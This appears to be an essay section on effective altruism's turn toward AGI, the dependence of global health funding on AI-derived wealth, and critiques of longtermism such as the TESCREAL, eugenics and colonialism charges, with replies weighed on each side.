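Spending on poverty and on AI risk can grow together more easily than the time people have to work on them. In March 2025 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It explained in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI could arrive soon and that there is still time to influence it before laws and norms settle. The charity would keep its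 older articles on other subjects online but do "little to no" research into careers unrelated to AI. It accepted that those subjects would become more neglected as a result.

When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced the change on the EA Forum, one member replied that the AI work should have had a separate name. The charity had spent thirteen years building a reputation as a place to compare many causes, and smaller newcomers could not replace it quickly. The member also feared that promising people would find it harder to reach work outside AI. A staff member answered that a separate website was still possible, but that the charity had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website. The charity had also ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was smaller than it looked.

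80,000 Hours has since changed the forecast behind its decision without reversing the decision. It described AGI by 2030 as plausible in the original announcement and kept that wording on its website through January 2026. It then changed the wording to "within the next decade" because it thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

Some effective altruists worry more broadly that members increasingly see themselves simply as AI safety workers and have stopped comparing causes, the practice that led many of them to care about malaria. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observes that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups at universities. His "third way" is for EA to take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, rather than fade away or return to its original causes. This includes work on subjects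 that AI safety researchers tend to neglect, such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk that a few people use AI to seize power.

MacAskill wants about 15% of effective altruists to work mainly on these newer subjects, rising to 30% or more, and wants about half of the movement's online debate to be about the transition. He keeps global health on his list and suggests studying how the transition could benefit the global poor as much as possible. But nearly all the causes he would add concern AI or the distant future, so a movement that followed his plan would spend a smaller share of its attention on present-day poverty.

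The charge that AI has displaced other causes is more convincing for attention than for money, since 80,000 Hours itself expects other causes to lose out. But people have not abandoned global health. GiveWell grew from 38 researchers to 79 in about two years, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

### Nets and the AI boom

The surge in health funding has started a different dispute. Coefficient Giving says much of the money it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. It does not name the assets, but effective altruists think it means wealth from AI companies, and they are probably right. In March 2026 the funder's chief executive wrote that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy, and MacAskill expects hundreds of people whose wealth is tied to AI to give away billions of dollars.

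Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the amount is hard to predict because it is the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that their owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health and wellbeing. If the assets are worth $100 billion, the owners give away 10%, and a fifth of that goes to global health and wellbeing, the total is $2 billion. If each of the three numbers is half as large, the total is only $250 million. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be far more than it expects as to be little or nothing.

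Programmes for the poor are unusually exposed to such swings. Many of GiveWell's programmes can grow or shrink easily, and the ones that need Coefficient Giving's money tend to be close to its funding bar, so a small change in the bar adds or removes many of them. When Coefficient Giving's assets fell by a third, its annual commitment to GiveWell's programmes fell by 71%. Another fall could leave charities without the money to pay for staff and regions they had added.

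Critics within EA add that GiveWell and its largest funder now depend on the same uncertain source, and that this makes the whole field fragile. Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to rely less on any single funder, including itself. In September 2026 it invited proposals for new funds that could each attract $100 million or more from other donors. It has also asked for proposals on how transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes the world, would affect its work on global health and wellbeing.

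New funds would spread decisions among more people, but if their donors also made their fortunes in AI, giving would still depend on that industry. If governments slowed AI development to make it safer, and AI companies lost value as a result, there would be less money for malaria nets.

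## Do the TESCREAL and colonialism charges hold?

Some critics say effective altruism carries on eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Others say it repeats the habits of colonial rule. Looking at the movement's budgets can't settle these charges, which concern where its ideas come from and what entitles its members to act for everyone.

### The TESCREAL paper

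Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the eugenics accusation in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They wanted to explain why companies are racing to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the values behind much of that race to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

The acronym covers seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. Extropians, an early branch of transhumanism, looked forward to unlimited growth and improvement. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence and abruptly change the world. Modern cosmists expect people to merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalists, a community that formed around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason and decide better. The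 other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

Jaiswal (2025), summarising Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its followers encouraged childbearing among people they considered fit and tried to prevent it among others. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. Globaia's online guide to the paper dates the word to 1957, the year the biologist Julian Huxley popularised it in an essay. Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

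The paper then argues that the seven movements share people, money and ideas. It places Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in several of them. It attributes tens of billions of dollars in funding to present and former billionaires, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The shared ideas include a belief that advanced AI will bring either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ.

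Gebru and Torres also argue that trying to build a system that does everything is already causing harm. They say developers cannot properly test such a system because nobody has defined what it should and should not do. They add that building it uses up resources at the expense of marginalised people, and that companies that call this work "AI safety" can avoid blame for the damage their products already do.

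### What the replies answer

*Against TESCREALISM*, an essay by an effective altruist, denies the claim about history and traces the movement to MacAskill and Ord rather than to eugenicists. The essay is right about the work on poverty, which owes most to the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people should help strangers in distant countries. It is less convincing about existential risk, because that part of the movement descends partly from transhumanism. Bostrom, who did much to make extinction an academic subject, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later founded the Oxford institute where Ord worked.

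An idea's origins alone don't discredit it. Galton also pioneered the study of correlation, which medical researchers still use. The history would matter more if the old attitudes had survived, and critics have some evidence that they did in individuals. Crary notes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that in January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an anti-Black email he had written in the mid-1990s, in words she considers racist too. But the case for worrying about AI does not rely on any claim about race or heredity. In Ord's scenario, a system only has to be able to outmanoeuvre people, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity that IQ tests measure.

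The claim that TESCREAL is one ideology is the weakest part of the paper. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen, also on the list of billionaires, thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Both men assume that machines can surpass people and that AI will shape much of the future, so the acronym identifies a shared background, but you can't use it to predict whether someone wants to build AGI or ban it. *Against TESCREALISM* admits to not knowing what roughly half of the seven movements are.

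Gebru and Torres allow for some of this. Jaiswal quotes their statement that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Torres has since written that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals are not TESCREALists, which excludes many people who give to malaria charities. The label also describes the funding poorly, since Moskovitz's fortune paid for most of the $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

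Effective altruists have said much less about present harm, a criticism that does not depend on the TESCREAL acronym. If nobody can thoroughly test an all-purpose system, its builders' beliefs do not change that. Effective altruists also helped to start the race to build such systems. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. These funders hoped to make the leading developers more careful, but they also helped those companies to grow.

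*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, repeats the charge and adds that the threat of apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to build AGI first. It also argues that the humanity they promise to liberate does not really include Black and marginalised people. The point about racing to build AGI fits the founders of some AI companies, but not Yudkowsky or the campaigners for a pause. Gebru and Torres propose building only well-defined systems for particular purposes. Many people who worry about extinction would welcome this, because nobody would then build the systems they fear.

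Defenders of longtermism have also attacked Torres's proposals, which have included slowing or halting technological innovation. People in poor countries would lose a great deal from a slowdown or halt, including cheaper solar power and better malaria vaccines. This is a fair objection to Torres, but it has no bearing on where longtermism came from or what AI companies are doing now.

### Rich lives and poor lives

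The most difficult text for longtermists is a passage in Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead argued that what matters most is how actions affect the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He distinguished an action's immediate benefits from its "ripple effects", the indirect consequences for the future. He reasoned that people in richer countries innovate and produce more, so saving one of them may have larger ripple effects. It therefore seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

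Beckstead reasoned the same way about animals. He had come to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important than other causes because it would do little to shape the far future.

Critics have given the passage much attention, partly because Ord praised the dissertation. Torres has used it to link longtermism with white supremacy, and Crary cites it as evidence of a racist strain in longtermist thinking. She reports in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that Beckstead later added a note to the passage, denying that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning.

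Beckstead's defenders cite his conduct. He joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and started its first group in the United States. As a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year, he gave thousands of dollars to help people in poor countries. That is good evidence about his motives, but it does not address Crary's objection to the reasoning.

A better defence relies on the words "other things being equal", because the cost of saving a life differs greatly between rich and poor countries. If saving a life cost $1 million in a rich country and $5,000 in a poor one, a donor could save 200 people in the poor country for the price of one in the rich country. Even if ripple effects were proportional to income, and incomes differed fifty-fold, the money would still do four times as much good in the poor country.

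This works for donations but not when the costs are the same. If officials have one dose of a vaccine and two patients who need it equally, one in Boston and one in Maputo, Mozambique, Beckstead's reasoning favours the patient in Boston. Governments faced similar choices when Covid vaccines were scarce. Beckstead's reasoning gives the two patients' own interests the same weight, as equal concern requires, but adds extra weight for how useful each is to others. That extra weight goes to people who already have more, so the reasoning does badly on fair shares.

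Beckstead left this problem open. He wrote that he was asking only how good it is to shape the far future, not how that compares with "special obligations or issues of justice". He also wrote that nobody knows how much ordinary actions affect the far future, or whether the effects are good. The bonus is therefore a guess. In the year 1000, Baghdad was a far greater centre of learning than London, and the same reasoning would have favoured people there. But better forecasts would not remove the problem, because a longtermist who believes the patient in Maputo has an equal claim to the vaccine would still need a principle of justice to limit the pursuit of the best future.

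### Worlds that have already ended

The charge of colonialism combines three complaints. The first is that people who warn about the end of the world overlook the peoples whose worlds colonisers destroyed. The second is that "humanity's potential" is a name for the expansion of one culture. The third, and most practical, is that outsiders make decisions for the poor.

The historical complaint has an obvious basis. After Europeans reached the Americas in 1492, disease, war and forced labour killed most of the people living there, by some estimates nine in ten. Their descendants may wonder why the end of the world became urgent only when it threatened everyone else. Bostrom once described a catastrophe that humanity could recover from as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He added in the next sentence that people should perhaps regard both this and an existential catastrophe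 as unimaginably bad.

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute in New York, Singh and Vale argue that people in the Global South already face dangers from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the predicted ones. They cite a United Nations report that autonomous weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya. They also expect chatbots to replace many call-centre workers in countries such as the Philippines, and poor countries to bear much of the damage from mining for electronics and from electronic waste. They argue that researchers should study how exposed and vulnerable each society is, since a shock that a rich country would survive could ruin a poor one.

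Their claim of equal magnitude goes too far. None of these harms could kill eight billion people, and most are reversible. Their point about vulnerability is better. A people can disappear while humanity survives, and that loss is permanent for them even if it barely changes the prospects of the species. Longtermists' usual definition of existential risk does not cover such a loss. But the history of colonisation also supports the effective altruists' fear of AI, because in many cases a more powerful group with different aims arrived and the people already there could not stop them.

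### Whose potential?

Longtermists want to protect humanity's potential, and critics ask who decided what that potential is. According to Singh and Vale, Bostrom understands it as "technological maturity", which includes the ability to colonise other planets. They see this as a plan to keep accumulating capital in the way that has already impoverished the Global South. They also argue that a future with safe superintelligence, ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people should count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, which includes reaching technological maturity in a form that is dismally and permanently flawed.

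Crary finds a similar preference in Ord. She quotes his warning that "forever preserving humanity as it is now" may squander humanity's legacy, and reads it as sympathy for re-engineering the species. Longtermists reply that the important word is "forever", and that Ord wants to leave the choice to future people. He also proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully about what it wants before doing anything irreversible.

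MacAskill gives the most direct answer to the complaint. In *What We Owe the Future*, he warns against locking in any one set of values, including those of people alive today. He wants a world in which different cultures can keep testing moral ideas against one another. A colonial empire that permanently imposed its religion and laws would be an example of what he fears. This is a strong reply to the claim that longtermism requires one culture to expand.

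However, it does not make longtermism neutral. Leaving other planets alone requires everyone to hold back, but a single determined group can settle them. Keeping every option open therefore tends to favour those with the means to settle. A long reflection has a similar difficulty, since somebody must decide who takes part, when it ends and what people may do in the meantime.

### Who decides?

Crary's objection to outsiders' decisions is partly about philanthropy. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that wealthy foundations can define what counts as good without answering to the public. Their tax exemptions also let them spend money that voters could otherwise have controlled. She adds that effective altruists measure well-being from too far away to see injustice. For example, understanding why a community is poor may require knowing who took its land, which a calculation of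 deaths prevented per dollar leaves out.

Effective altruists can point to some consultation on global health. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed about 1,800 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana on how they would weigh saving lives against raising incomes, and GiveWell used their answers in its calculations. This gave the respondents some influence but no control. People can at least refuse a malaria net, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe or of the rules that powerful countries adopt to prevent one.

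The best reply is that AI companies have already made a decision for everyone, and people trying to stop a danger need less permission than those creating it. Someone who smells smoke can wake the building without a vote. But this only justifies warning people and trying to stop the danger. Effective altruists also make choices where living people's interests differ. They fund some companies and back some laws over others, and some of them say how long the world should wait for a technology that might cure diseases. People in poor countries have their own interests in those choices, and the argument that extinction would kill them too does not show what they would choose.

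Some longtermists have made this criticism themselves. In one online debate, a longtermist admitted they would accept some loss to the world's poor for a small reduction in extinction risk, but thought it wrong to decide on their behalf. Another participant imagined very rich, mostly white people surviving a catastrophe in bunkers, which would prevent extinction but do nothing for anyone else. Others objected that no longtermist was proposing this, and that preventing extinction benefits people of every race. They were right, but they did not address the complaint about making this decision for the world's poor.

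Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, developed the criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" relies on moral views that most people do not share. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the question of which future would be best, so that experts could investigate the dangers without also choosing the goal. They also called for a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. Cremer later wrote that some senior scholars had privately feared losing funding if they criticised leading effective altruists and, if so, even people inside the movement had a limited say.

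Participation in effective altruism remains narrow. About three quarters of respondents to the movement's 2022 survey were white, although the survey was voluntary and may not represent the whole movement. Participation in international AI governance is narrow too. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from different regions. The panel gives researchers from poorer countries a formal role in assessing AI's risks, but no power over the companies that create those risks.

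In a 2023 paper, *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan argue that Global South countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of countries, could have considerable influence over efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. Three of their four arguments concern how developers build advanced models and where people use them. The fourth is that countries in the Global South have often shaped international rules and institutions. For example, Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to ban nuclear weapons from their region, and later persuaded the nuclear powers to promise to respect the ban.

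Their examples also show how uneven that influence is. India has more than a billion potential customers, and Singapore is among the world's richest countries per person. Mozambique has neither advantage, so it would have to rely on a coalition or an international body where its vote counts.
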